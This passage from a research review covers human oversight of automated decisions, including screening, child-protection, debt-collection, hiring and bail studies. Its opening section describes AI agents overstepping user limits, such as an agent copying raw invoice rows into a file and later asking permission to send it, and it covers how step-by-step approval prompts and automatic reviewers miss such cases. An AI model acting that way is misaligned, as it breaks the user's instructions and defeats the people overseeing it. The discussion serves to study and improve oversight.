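Better prompts might therefore help more than fewer prompts. In consequence-based approval, the prompt shows people what an action would cause, given what the agent has already done. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, requests permission to send the file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so a prompt that shows only this step does not reveal that the file contains raw invoice rows.

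Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them on actions that broke the user's instructions. People with a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the forbidden actions. Adding the exact details of the action cut this to 43.3%, and adding the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps cut it to 32.5%. A fourth group, which saw the same facts as in the log with a statement of the combined consequence, approved 24.2%.

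Most of the improvement came simply from giving people the facts. The consequence statement's estimated benefit over the log was 7.9 percentage points, with a range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so it may have been no better than the log. The statement didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps. People also took about twice as long with it as with the conventional prompt (33 seconds against 16) and approved slightly fewer legitimate actions. At 33 seconds each, reviewing the 720 Codex actions would take more than six and a half hours, so this kind of prompt is practical only after a filter has removed most of the queue.

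More detail can also mislead users. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a redesigned display of an agent's steps and found that it raised users' confidence, especially when they were wrong. The display used green ticks to mark requirements as completed, and some of these ticks were incorrect, which may have contributed to the effect.

### Reviewing plans and placing checks

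Another remedy is to have people approve a plan before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests they think harder about plans. But they may be rejecting plans they merely dislike, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they catch dangerous ones.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 people on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Participants who could edit the plan and intervene in its execution fixed some faulty plans and mistakes. But in some tasks their involvement made the plan worse, and they still trusted plausible plans that were wrong. The study used an older model, so people may now find less to fix.

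Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, placed checks during the task. If an agent makes a mistake at step 5 of 30 and the user looks only at the end, most of the work has to be redone. Checking every step avoids this but wastes time on correct ones. They used a model to place checkpoints where they would minimise the expected total time, including repairs. Among 48 participants, these checkpoints cut completion time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% preferred them. But the method depends on being able to redo a step, which is possible with a spreadsheet but not with a message that the agent has already sent.

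That is the reason to treat irreversible actions separately. Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts show whether and how the user can undo an action, with stronger warnings when they can't. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. Neither study tested its proposal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists further remedies for tired reviewers, including enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors that reveal when someone has stopped looking, but does not test them either.

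Developers have tested automatic review more thoroughly than any of these changes to the prompt. In OpenAI's evaluation, the Codex reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. Anthropic found that when its filter missed a real case, it had usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. A request to "clean up" some code, for instance, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows what the request meant, so developers could use the prompt to ask about that rather than whether a command looks safe.

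## Trials in working services: breast screening, child protection, debt collection and hiring

Few participants in the experiments described so far had much to lose from a wrong decision. In a trial in a working service, researchers assign real patients, families or customers to different arrangements, usually at random, and track what happens to them. This can take years, so the software is often out of date by the time the results appear. But such a trial can count missed cancers and injured children instead of wrong answers, and it includes whatever staff do besides reading the score, such as checking an old file or arguing in a meeting.

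Selective labels are a problem here too, because women who get an all-clear don't have biopsies, and agencies don't visit families whose reports they set aside. The screening and child protection trials each needed another way to learn the outcomes in these cases.

### One radiologist or two

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could pick out the women whose mammograms need only one reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites either to standard double reading or to screening with Transpara, a commercial AI system that scores each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on the images, but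 radiologists still decided every case.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the final results.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
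|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, but they also recalled 83 more women. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the programme did not recall, stayed the same.

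These detection figures leave out the cancers that everybody missed. To find out whether removing the second reader from most examinations had done harm, the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after an all-clear. They had decided beforehand to call the new arrangement "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met this standard.

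ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) says AI reduced diagnoses in the years after screening by 12%, but the trial doesn't establish a reduction. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 cancers per 1,000 women, with an uncertainty range that includes zero.

The evidence for improved sensitivity is statistically stronger, but it needs interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening caught, which was 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. If the 76 extra cancers found with AI would otherwise have come to light within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Unless the AI group happened to contain more cancers from the start, most of the extra ones would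 have appeared after two years or never. Screening is meant to find cancers early, but finding those that would never have appeared is overdiagnosis, which means treatment for a disease that would not have troubled the patient. About 30% of the extra cancers were in situ, meaning that they had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths, so it is unknown how many of the extra cancers would have appeared later and how many never would have.

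The trial also tested two changes at once, marking images and using fewer readers. Two radiologists with marked images might have found still more cancers, and one without them might have found fewer, but the trial had no groups to test either possibility. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, the team is now also scoring the control group's images, which should let them compare low-risk and high-risk examinations under both arrangements. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists, since at least one still read every examination.

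### Letting the software clear the low-risk tier

A Spanish trial, AITIC, did remove the last reader for some examinations. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,301 women who had routine screening between March 2022 and January 2024. The trial also used Transpara. Under the AI strategy, examinations with scores of 1 to 7 were automated cases, which counted as normal without a radiologist looking at them. Those with scores of 8 to 10 were assisted cases, which two radiologists read with the AI's help.

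The researchers used a paired design, in which every examination went through both the AI strategy and ordinary double reading without AI. This works well for triage because radiologists also read the examinations that the software had cleared. If they found a cancer in one of them, the researchers knew that the AI strategy would have missed it. The women were protected because ordinary reading continued.

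OncoDaily's summary of the trial, *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, gives the counts used to calculate the following table.

| Which strategy found the cancer | Cancers |
|---|---|
| Both | 174 |
| Only the AI strategy | 54 |
| Only standard reading, after the software had passed the case to radiologists | 13 |
| Only standard reading, after the software had cleared the case | 11 |
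| Total | 252 |

The AI strategy found 228 cancers, 15% more than the 198 found by standard reading. Radiologists' readings fell by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768. But the AI strategy would have missed 24 cancers that standard reading found, and in 11 of those cases no person would have seen the images.

The AI cleared the lower tier and advised radiologists on the upper tier. All 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found were in the upper tier, since clearing the lower tier can't find any cancers. If the programme had cleared scores of 1 to 7 and radiologists had read the rest exactly as they did without AI, it would have found 198 − 11 = 187 cancers. That is 5.6% fewer than standard reading, which is worse than the 5% loss that the researchers had set as their limit. Clearing the lower tier saved the time, and the advice on the upper tier more than made up for the cancers missed in the lower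 one. A programme that adopted only the automated clearing would get a worse result than the trial's headline suggests.

The same reasoning applies to recalls, which rose from 4.8% of women to 5.5%, a relative increase of 14.8%. This is well outside the 5% margin, so the AI strategy failed its test on this measure. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, wrongly reported that it passed. Nobody recalls a woman whose examination the software has cleared, so every recall came from the upper tier. Based on the published percentages, the AI strategy led to roughly 220 more recalls and detected roughly 30 more cancers, so about 190 more women would have had a false alarm.

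Whether 11 missed cancers are too many depends on how the programme would use the time saved. Standard reading found the 11 among 19,917 examinations that the software cleared, or about one in 1,800. Reading each examination twice took 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each cancer. A service short of radiologists could probably use that many readings better elsewhere, though a woman with one of the 11 cancers might disagree. Nine of the 11 were in examinations by tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered image, although fewer than half the women had this type of examination. A programme that uses tomosynthesis might therefore want to clear examinations in a narrower range of scores.

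Eleven is also a minimum, because the table leaves out any cancer that both the radiologists and the software missed. Following the women for interval cancers would show how many of these there were, but it wouldn't allow a comparison of the strategies, because every woman had the benefit of both. MASAI's two groups were separate, so their interval cancers could be compared, but the trial couldn't show which individual cancers the other arrangement would have caught. A programme considering full automation of its low-risk tier would want evidence from both kinds of study.

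Newer software may lower the number. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared Transpara 1.7, the version in both trials, with version 2.1 on 117,709 past examinations. For cancers found at screening, the AUC rose from 0.949 to 0.976, and the newer version gave more of them the top score. A threshold of 7 is therefore a different policy on the new version than on the old one, so a service that upgrades has to check its threshold again.

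### Adding a reader instead of removing one

A Scottish service used AI in the opposite way. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Aberdeen in which two radiologists read every mammogram as usual, without seeing the AI's result. If they decided against a recall but the AI recommended one, the case went to a further human review. Among 10,889 women, 1,345 such reviews led to 55 recalls and the detection of 11 additional cancers.

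Reviewers completed 63% of the reviews within 30 seconds. In over half of the reviews that ended without a recall, they saw the same feature on an earlier mammogram. As with the broken-leg cue from the discussion of appeals, a single extra fact settled the matter. But this use of AI adds work. De Vries and colleagues report savings of up to 44%, but these come from simulations in which the AI replaces some second readings, and they acknowledge that a simulation can't show how radiologists would behave with a different workload.

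The Aberdeen evaluation also ran into a problem that a simulation would not include. An old coding error caused sessions to time out after 30 minutes of inactivity, and the images of 4,992 women never reached the AI. This did no harm because two people were reading all the images anyway. A service that relied on software for two thirds of its readings would have to find staff at short notice to do them.

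### Which families to investigate

Child-protection agencies have a harder sorting problem than screening programmes, because an investigation is intrusive and may itself do harm. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday morning, small teams of social workers there review the new reports of abuse and neglect. They read out what the caller said, look up the family's history and decide together whether to send an investigator. They do so in about 30% of cases, and the other families often never learn that they were reported.

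The algorithm gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a risk below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The algorithm relied mainly on the household's past dealings with the agency and did not use the new allegation, which only the team knew. The researchers randomised by household, so teams saw scores for some families and not for others. A family kept its status if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports.

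Grimon and Mills measured success with statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated. They combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment, such as injuries and exposure to drugs, into one index of harm. Where teams could see the score, children's later harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 per 100 children to about 13.

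The injury figure is uncertain. Its p-value is 0.068, so a difference at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if the score had no effect. An earlier version of the paper put the reduction at 29%, and the sample has changed between drafts. The current version leaves out 544 children whose reports went to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool. The study is also part of a research programme that the tool's main developer helps lead. The result may still be right, but these are good reasons to rely on the direction of the effect more than its size.

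When teams had the score, they investigated about as many children as they did without it, and about the same share of high-scoring children. Yet they seem to have chosen better. Grimon and Mills compared the uninvestigated children in the two groups. Randomisation had made the full groups alike at the start, so if the uninvestigated children did better in one group, its teams must have been better at recognising who was safe. Harm among uninvestigated children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, though this difference too is only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% without it.

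Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped the teams, even though they did not follow it, by saving them the work of piecing together a family's history and leaving them more time to ask what had changed. When the score was available, the teams mentioned siblings and custody somewhat more often in their notes, and used more words such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all of the benefit came from complicated reports, such as those where the notes contained a question mark or the word "unclear". The researchers can't exclude the possibility that any number on the screen would have reminded people to consider the history.

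### Risk is not the same as benefit

Grimon and Mills offer another explanation for why the teams were right not to follow the score, and it applies well beyond child protection. The score estimates how likely a bad outcome is, but an agency with too few investigators needs to know how much a visit would change that likelihood.

Suppose one child has a 40% risk of serious harm, but an investigator came last month and a caseworker calls every week, so another investigation would reduce the risk only to 38%. A second child has a 15% risk because a violent relative has just moved in, and an investigation would reduce it to 5%. The first child ranks higher by risk, but the second ranks higher by benefit, because investigating the second case would prevent five times as much expected harm. In Colorado, 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation within the previous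 year.

The earlier threshold calculations left this out because they assumed that risk determines the right treatment. In debt collection it often doesn't. Customers with green accounts are likely to pay, but many would have paid without a call. A trained caller may therefore achieve more with a lower-scoring account. To estimate benefit, an organisation has to compare similar cases that it treated differently, which past records seldom allow. Grimon and Mills did not measure the benefit of a visit for individual children either. Their explanation fits the results, but they have not tested it directly.

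### Estimating a policy that nobody could run

The researchers could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires an investigation for certain allegations, whatever the family's history, and prohibits one for others. Instead, they estimated a limit on how well the algorithm could have performed.

They took the children whose teams had no score, ranked them by the score they would have had, and assumed that the algorithm would select the top 30% for investigation. This sorts the children into four groups, according to whether the team investigated them and whether the algorithm would have selected them.

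| Team without the score | Algorithm | Harm that the estimate assigns to the child |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | Would investigate | What the hospital records show |
| Did not investigate | Would not investigate | What the hospital records show |
| Investigated | Would not investigate | What the hospital records show, as if losing the visit did no harm |
| Did not investigate | Would investigate | What the records show minus an assumed benefit, R |

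In the first two rows, the decision would have been the same, so the outcome is known. The third row rests on an assumption that favours the algorithm. In the last row, nobody knows what a visit would have achieved, so the researchers tried a range of values for R. They never let a child's estimated harm fall below that of a child with no relevant hospital visits. If a child's harm index was 0.8 and R is 0.5, the estimate is 0.3.

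Even with that help, the algorithm alone did not beat teams that had the score. The teams did slightly better for any R below one standard deviation, though the difference could be due to chance. One standard deviation is a large allowance, since children who went into foster care during the trial differed from the others by only about half that much. The algorithm alone would also have selected more Hispanic children and more children from low-income families for investigation than the teams did.

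Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm were complementary. That is likely, given how generous the third row is, but it is an inference from assumptions, not a result of the trial. It also concerns an algorithm that had no information about the allegation. A system that used the caller's account might do much better alone, but this estimate doesn't show how much better.

They also considered a milder policy, as in Pittsburgh, in which a very high score makes an investigation compulsory. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams without the score did not investigate, later harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a compulsory investigation might have helped. For teams that could see the score, the equivalent figure was only 0.1. These teams were already choosing to investigate most of the children the rule was meant to catch.

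### A second trial with a different response

A more recent trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, found that staff did respond most to the highest risk scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and some of them received a risk score along with the usual records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, but little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

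The two scores are probably similar, since the Centre for Social Data Analytics, which built the Colorado tool, announced that Northampton had hired it to build one there too (CSDA, 2021). The decisions differ more. The Colorado teams chose whether to send someone to visit a family, with the new allegation in front of them and the law limiting their choice. The Northampton supervisors were dealing with investigations and could influence what a family received afterwards. A family with a long history may gain little from another visit but a good deal from sustained help, or from a placement if the danger is serious. Risk may therefore be a reasonable guide to benefit at the later decision and a poor one at the earlier, though neither trial tested this.

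The two trials also measure success differently. In Colorado, later reports fell by a statistically insignificant 5%, although hospital visits improved. Grimon and Mills consider such reports a noisy measure because they depend on who happens to be in contact with the child. Later reports are harder still to interpret in Northampton, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom someone might have reported. More placements could therefore reduce later reports even if some of the placements were mistakes. A placement is a far more drastic step than a visit, and hospital records would be stronger evidence that the additional placements were justified.

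### When the machine makes the call

In the examples so far, the machine has sorted cases or given advice, and people have acted. At the Chinese online lender studied by Choi and colleagues, the machine itself phoned people who were late with a payment. The AI callers could understand speech, answer questions and explain what happens to borrowers who default. Like the human callers, they tried to get borrowers to promise to pay.

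The first comparison uses the lender's rule for assigning new overdue debts. Nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan stayed with AI callers permanently, while larger ones went to human callers by the sixth day. Debts of 299 and 301 yuan are otherwise much alike, so a jump in repayments at 300 yuan shows the effect of using human callers. After about a month, the AI callers had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the human callers had. After a year, the gap was still around 5 points.

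In the second comparison, the lender took a random tenth of its larger overdue debts each month. People called half of these borrowers from the start. AI called the other half for the first five days, and then people took over.

| Days overdue | AI's shortfall, in percentage points of the overdue amount |
|---|---|
| 5 (last day of AI calls) | 12 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.8 |

The remaining 0.8 points barely shrank over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had first heard from AI were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments. But when the first call came from an inexperienced person, or from a person at a weekend, the shortfall largely disappeared within days.

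Human callers phoned borrowers more often, by nearly one call a day, which partly explains the difference. But even in the first answered call, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to the AI than to a person, and they kept fewer of the promises they made to it. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine.

Five days of AI calls therefore lost the lender money that human callers could not fully recover afterwards. This matters for triage in general, because organisations tend to treat an automated first stage as harmless if a person takes over later. The loss may still be acceptable for small debts. Five percentage points of a 300-yuan debt is 15 yuan, or about $2, and after deducting callers' wages, the AI did as well as people on the smaller debts. People remained the better choice for larger ones. The calculation leaves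 out the costs of recruiting and training callers and of developing the software.

When the lender upgraded its AI in 2021, the new version collected 3 points more in the first five days. The people who took over on day six then collected 3 points less, because the easier borrowers had already paid, so the total hardly changed. A manager who judged the two stages separately would have seen an improvement in the AI's results and thought that the human callers had become worse at their jobs.

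These AI callers dated from 2021, and their upgrades mainly improved speech recognition and understanding. Current voice systems hold far better conversations, so the measured size of the gap is out of date. People's reluctance to keep a promise to a machine might last longer if it depends on knowing that the caller is a machine. Choi and colleagues cite a study by Luo and colleagues (2019) in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient people did, but their success rate fell by 80% when they disclosed at the start of the call that they were AI. A better voice would not solve that problem, and a rule requiring callers to identify themselves as AI would make it worse.

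Choi and colleagues report that in Zhou's study, human callers brought in more repayments when an algorithm picked the borrowers than when collection officers did. In debt collection, then, a machine did better than people at choosing whom to call but worse at making the calls.

### When the machine asks the questions

In a hiring trial, the machine gathered information instead. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes the trial, run with a recruitment firm that fills customer-service jobs in the Philippines. About 70,000 applicants had an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview, looked at the applicant's score on a standardised test and decided whether to make an offer.

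Applicants in the AI group received 12% more job offers, were 18% more likely to start work and were 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. The last two figures are almost the same, so those who started after an AI interview stayed at about the same rate as the others. This is some evidence that recruiters had not merely become more lenient, although a month is a short time to judge an employee. When given the choice, 78% of applicants chose the AI interviewer.

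The transcripts show that AI interviews brought out more of the information that matters for hiring. Recruiters gave those interviews higher marks but put more weight on the test score when they decided. So even though people made every decision, changing who asked the questions changed how they decided. Green and Chen's participants similarly changed how they decided when they saw a risk score.

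The AI interviewer and the AI debt caller both talk to people on the phone, but the interviewer matched or beat human interviewers, while the debt caller fell well short of human callers. This may be because the interviewer is several years newer, or because applicants want to give good answers while late borrowers would rather not pay. The two trials can't separate these explanations. That would require a trial that assigns some late borrowers to a current voice agent and others to human callers.

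### Comparing the steps

| What the machine did | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gathered facts: interviewed job applicants | Assessed the interviews and decided | More offers, with similar retention among those who started |
| Analysed facts: scored families in Colorado | Decided which to investigate | Fewer hospital visits, with no more investigations |
| Chose the amount of attention: one reader or two in MASAI | Read every mammogram | 44% fewer readings and more cancers found |
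| Made the decision for low scores in AITIC | Read the higher scores with advice | 64% fewer readings, more cancers found, too many recalls |
| Acted: phoned late borrowers | Took over on day six, or never | Less money collected, with a lasting gap |

The results get less favourable further down the table, but five trials in four trades are too few to establish a rule, and voice systems have improved a great deal since the lender used AI callers in 2021. Which cases the software handled may explain the results as much as which step it performed. In both screening trials, people spent less time on examinations that the software rated as low risk and continued to handle the suspicious ones. The fact-checking experiments found that this division worked best. The lender set its threshold by the size of the debt and did not consider whether AI or a person would do better with each borrower.

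Only the lender permanently left difficult cases to a machine, and only when the debt was small. In AITIC, the software cleared only the low-risk examinations, and radiologists still read all of them in the background. The trials also ran under better conditions than most services can expect. MASAI's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the Colorado social workers were trained with examples of when the score should not decide a case. The social workers and the readers in Aberdeen also knew that researchers were studying their decisions. De Vries and colleagues think this may have improved even the ordinary double reading.

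## Observational studies of when staff follow or override scores

Few organisations run randomised trials, but many record what a score implied, what staff decided and what happened afterwards. A simple count from these records can't show whether overrides help, because some decisions prevent the relevant outcome from being observed (the selective labels problem). Researchers need another way to estimate the missing outcomes, such as using similar cases that a second decision maker treated differently, or cases where a fault displayed wrong scores.

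### Managers who hire against a test

The closest match to the coloured accounts comes from recruitment. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for the same low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills and personality, and an algorithm rated 48% of them green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the colour but could hire whomever they liked. After testing began, 445 managers made 91,000 hires from 400,000 applicants.

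The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, although the firms had paid for up to several weeks of training.

Hoffman and colleagues first checked whether people hired with the test stayed longer. The firms introduced it at different locations on different dates (a staggered roll-out), so the researchers could compare the change at a location that had just adopted the test with the change over the same months at one that hadn't. If the average stay rises from 100 to 130 days at the first and from 100 to 105 at the second (invented figures), the estimated effect of the test is 25 days, not 30. The method removes lasting differences between locations and anything that affects all of them, such as a recession. It can't separate the effect of the test from that of another change made at the same time, such as a pay rise. After adjusting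 for each firm's year-by-year changes and for local unemployment, they found that people hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

They then counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires one of each has passed over two greens for a yellow, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have put each of them ahead of three greens, for a maximum of six exceptions, so this manager's exception rate is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. The average rate was 22% of possible exceptions, not of hires.

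Managers who overruled the test more often made hires who left sooner. They should have made better hires if they overruled it only when they knew something useful. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an overruling rate one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points) was associated with stays about 6% shorter. These managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity, since their hires produced no more per hour, though only six of the firms supplied that figure.

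The main weakness is that the data show hires but not offers. If every green applicant turns the job down and the manager then hires a yellow one, the manager appears to have made an exception. But the result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs. They also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only 4% longer than the yellows, a difference that could be chance.

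This is good evidence that managers who often overruled the test would have done better to overrule it less. It doesn't show that they should never have overruled it, because Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who made more exceptions with managers who made fewer. These managers also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues expect a manager's own judgement to be worth more in complex jobs.

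### Judges compared at the same release rate

Selective labels are a worse problem in bail decisions, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a crime outside jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked around this problem using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants and release for the rest. Judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations, or 18% of all recommendations.

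A judge may override a score because of a different view of the defendant or because of a stricter or more lenient policy. To separate the two, the researchers held the number of releases fixed. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among those 80 with the rate expected among the 80 defendants with the lowest scores. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in strictness would release the same 80 people, so the two rates would match.

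Some of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants will have stayed in jail, so their outcomes are missing. But judges in this city work in rotation, and within a shift, defendants are assigned to them almost at random. The researchers could therefore estimate how low-scoring defendants behave when free by looking at judges who released nearly all of them. Where no judge was lenient enough, they extrapolated the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%.

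By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did worse than if they had picked defendants at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Misconduct was 15.9% among the people they released, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released. These figures suggest that the judges detained people who were safer than those they released, but that conclusion is shaky because the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point.

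The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it no less often than their colleagues. Experience, sex and political party didn't predict which judges were in this group, but former police officers were less likely to be. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after handling a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

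These judges had little opportunity to learn anything new. They generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and the prosecutor was almost never there. The study is therefore more informative about how judges choose than about how they gather facts. Its estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, which makes it hard for the city to adopt the obvious policy of letting only those judges override.

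### Cases on either side of a line

A threshold between tiers, like the Chinese lender's 300-yuan limit, lets researchers compare nearly identical cases. Here, the cases on either side received different advice. In the bail judges' city, the share of defendants judges released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice changed from release to detention. So the judges responded to the algorithm, however often they overrode it.

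Albright's Kentucky study also compares decisions over time, because defendants with 13 and 14 points already had different labels before the legislature recommended leniency for the lower group. McKay reports that decisions at 14 points didn't change when the recommendation was introduced, so the labels alone can't explain the rise in lenient decisions at 13. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation lets judges share the blame if someone they release commits a crime. Everyone can see that mistake, whereas nobody learns that a detained defendant would have behaved well.

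Threshold comparisons apply only to cases near the cutoff, and when the score is coarse, a one-point gap can reflect a real difference in risk. They also measure how much advice changes decisions, but not whether people were right to depart from it.

Assamidanov and Powell (2023) tried to answer that second question in *Striking a Balance*, a study of 8,352 parolees in Georgia whose scores lay next to a threshold between levels of supervision. Officers followed the score in 74% of these cases, chose stricter supervision in 15% and lighter supervision in 11%. Within three years, 55% of the parolees supervised more strictly than the score implied had a new arrest, compared with 62% of those whose officer followed the score. Assamidanov and Powell, one of whom works for the state's supervision department, treat the assignment of officers as random and conclude that stricter overrides reduced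 reoffending, while lighter ones made no significant difference.

That may be true, but it doesn't show that the officers judged well. An override changes how closely a parolee is supervised, and closer supervision might reduce arrests no matter who receives it. If so, an officer who picked parolees at random for extra supervision could get the same result. Crediting the officers' judgement would require evidence that the parolees they picked benefited more than others with the same score would have. The result for overrides to lighter supervision could be more useful, because it would mean that officers can save time without increasing crime, but the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that there was no effect.

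### Wrong scores on the screen

If staff notice when a score is wrong, they should override wrong scores more often than right ones. It would be unethical to test this by deliberately showing child-protection workers false scores, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed workers there false scores by accident.

The county introduced a risk score from 1 to 20 in August 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports to investigate. Staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate reports with the highest scores. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the score on the screen sometimes differed from the correct one, usually slightly. De-Arteaga and colleagues first described the episode in 2020. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the same researchers (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova) extended the analysis to 23,626 reports from before and after the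 tool was introduced.

Staff gave the tool some weight. Among reports whose correct score was high enough to call for an investigation by default, the share they investigated rose from 65% before the tool was introduced to 77% afterwards. Among other reports, it fell from 61% to 49%. Yet staff investigated the highest-risk reports at the same rate whether or not the fault had removed the default from the screen. They were more likely to investigate a report whose displayed score was too low than a correctly scored report with the same true risk, and those investigations more often led to services for the family.

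In 41 reports, the tool's score was too high and wrongly triggered a requirement for a supervisor's approval to take no action. Staff investigated these reports more often, and those investigations led to services less often. This hints at automation bias, but 41 reports are too few to be sure.

The fault also didn't affect scores at random. Wiping out a family's records lowers the score most for families with long records, who may be at higher risk in ways that staff would have noticed anyway. Fogliato and colleagues can therefore show that staff didn't follow the score blindly, but not exactly how many errors they corrected. Unlike the bail judges, the staff knew what the caller had said and could open the original records, where the missing history was still visible. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, and someone who has only ever worked with the score might not think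 to check those records.

### Whether overrides narrow racial gaps

Before Allegheny County introduced the tool, staff investigated 68% of reports involving Black children and 59% of other reports. Afterwards they investigated 62% and 53%, so the gap stayed at nine percentage points. If the county had selected the same number of reports by score alone, the gap would have been 15 points (66% against 51%). Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that staff followed the score differently depending on race. Staff decisions produced a smaller gap than the score alone would have because staff also used other information.

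Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the same tool. With data from 2010 to 2020, they estimate that it reduced the racial gap in investigations by 31%, and by 48% among reports with equal risk scores. The gap in removals from home within three months also fell by about half. To rule out other trends, they used reports that state law requires the county to investigate, whatever the score. The tool couldn't affect that decision, so if the gap had been closing for an unrelated reason, it should have closed among these reports too.

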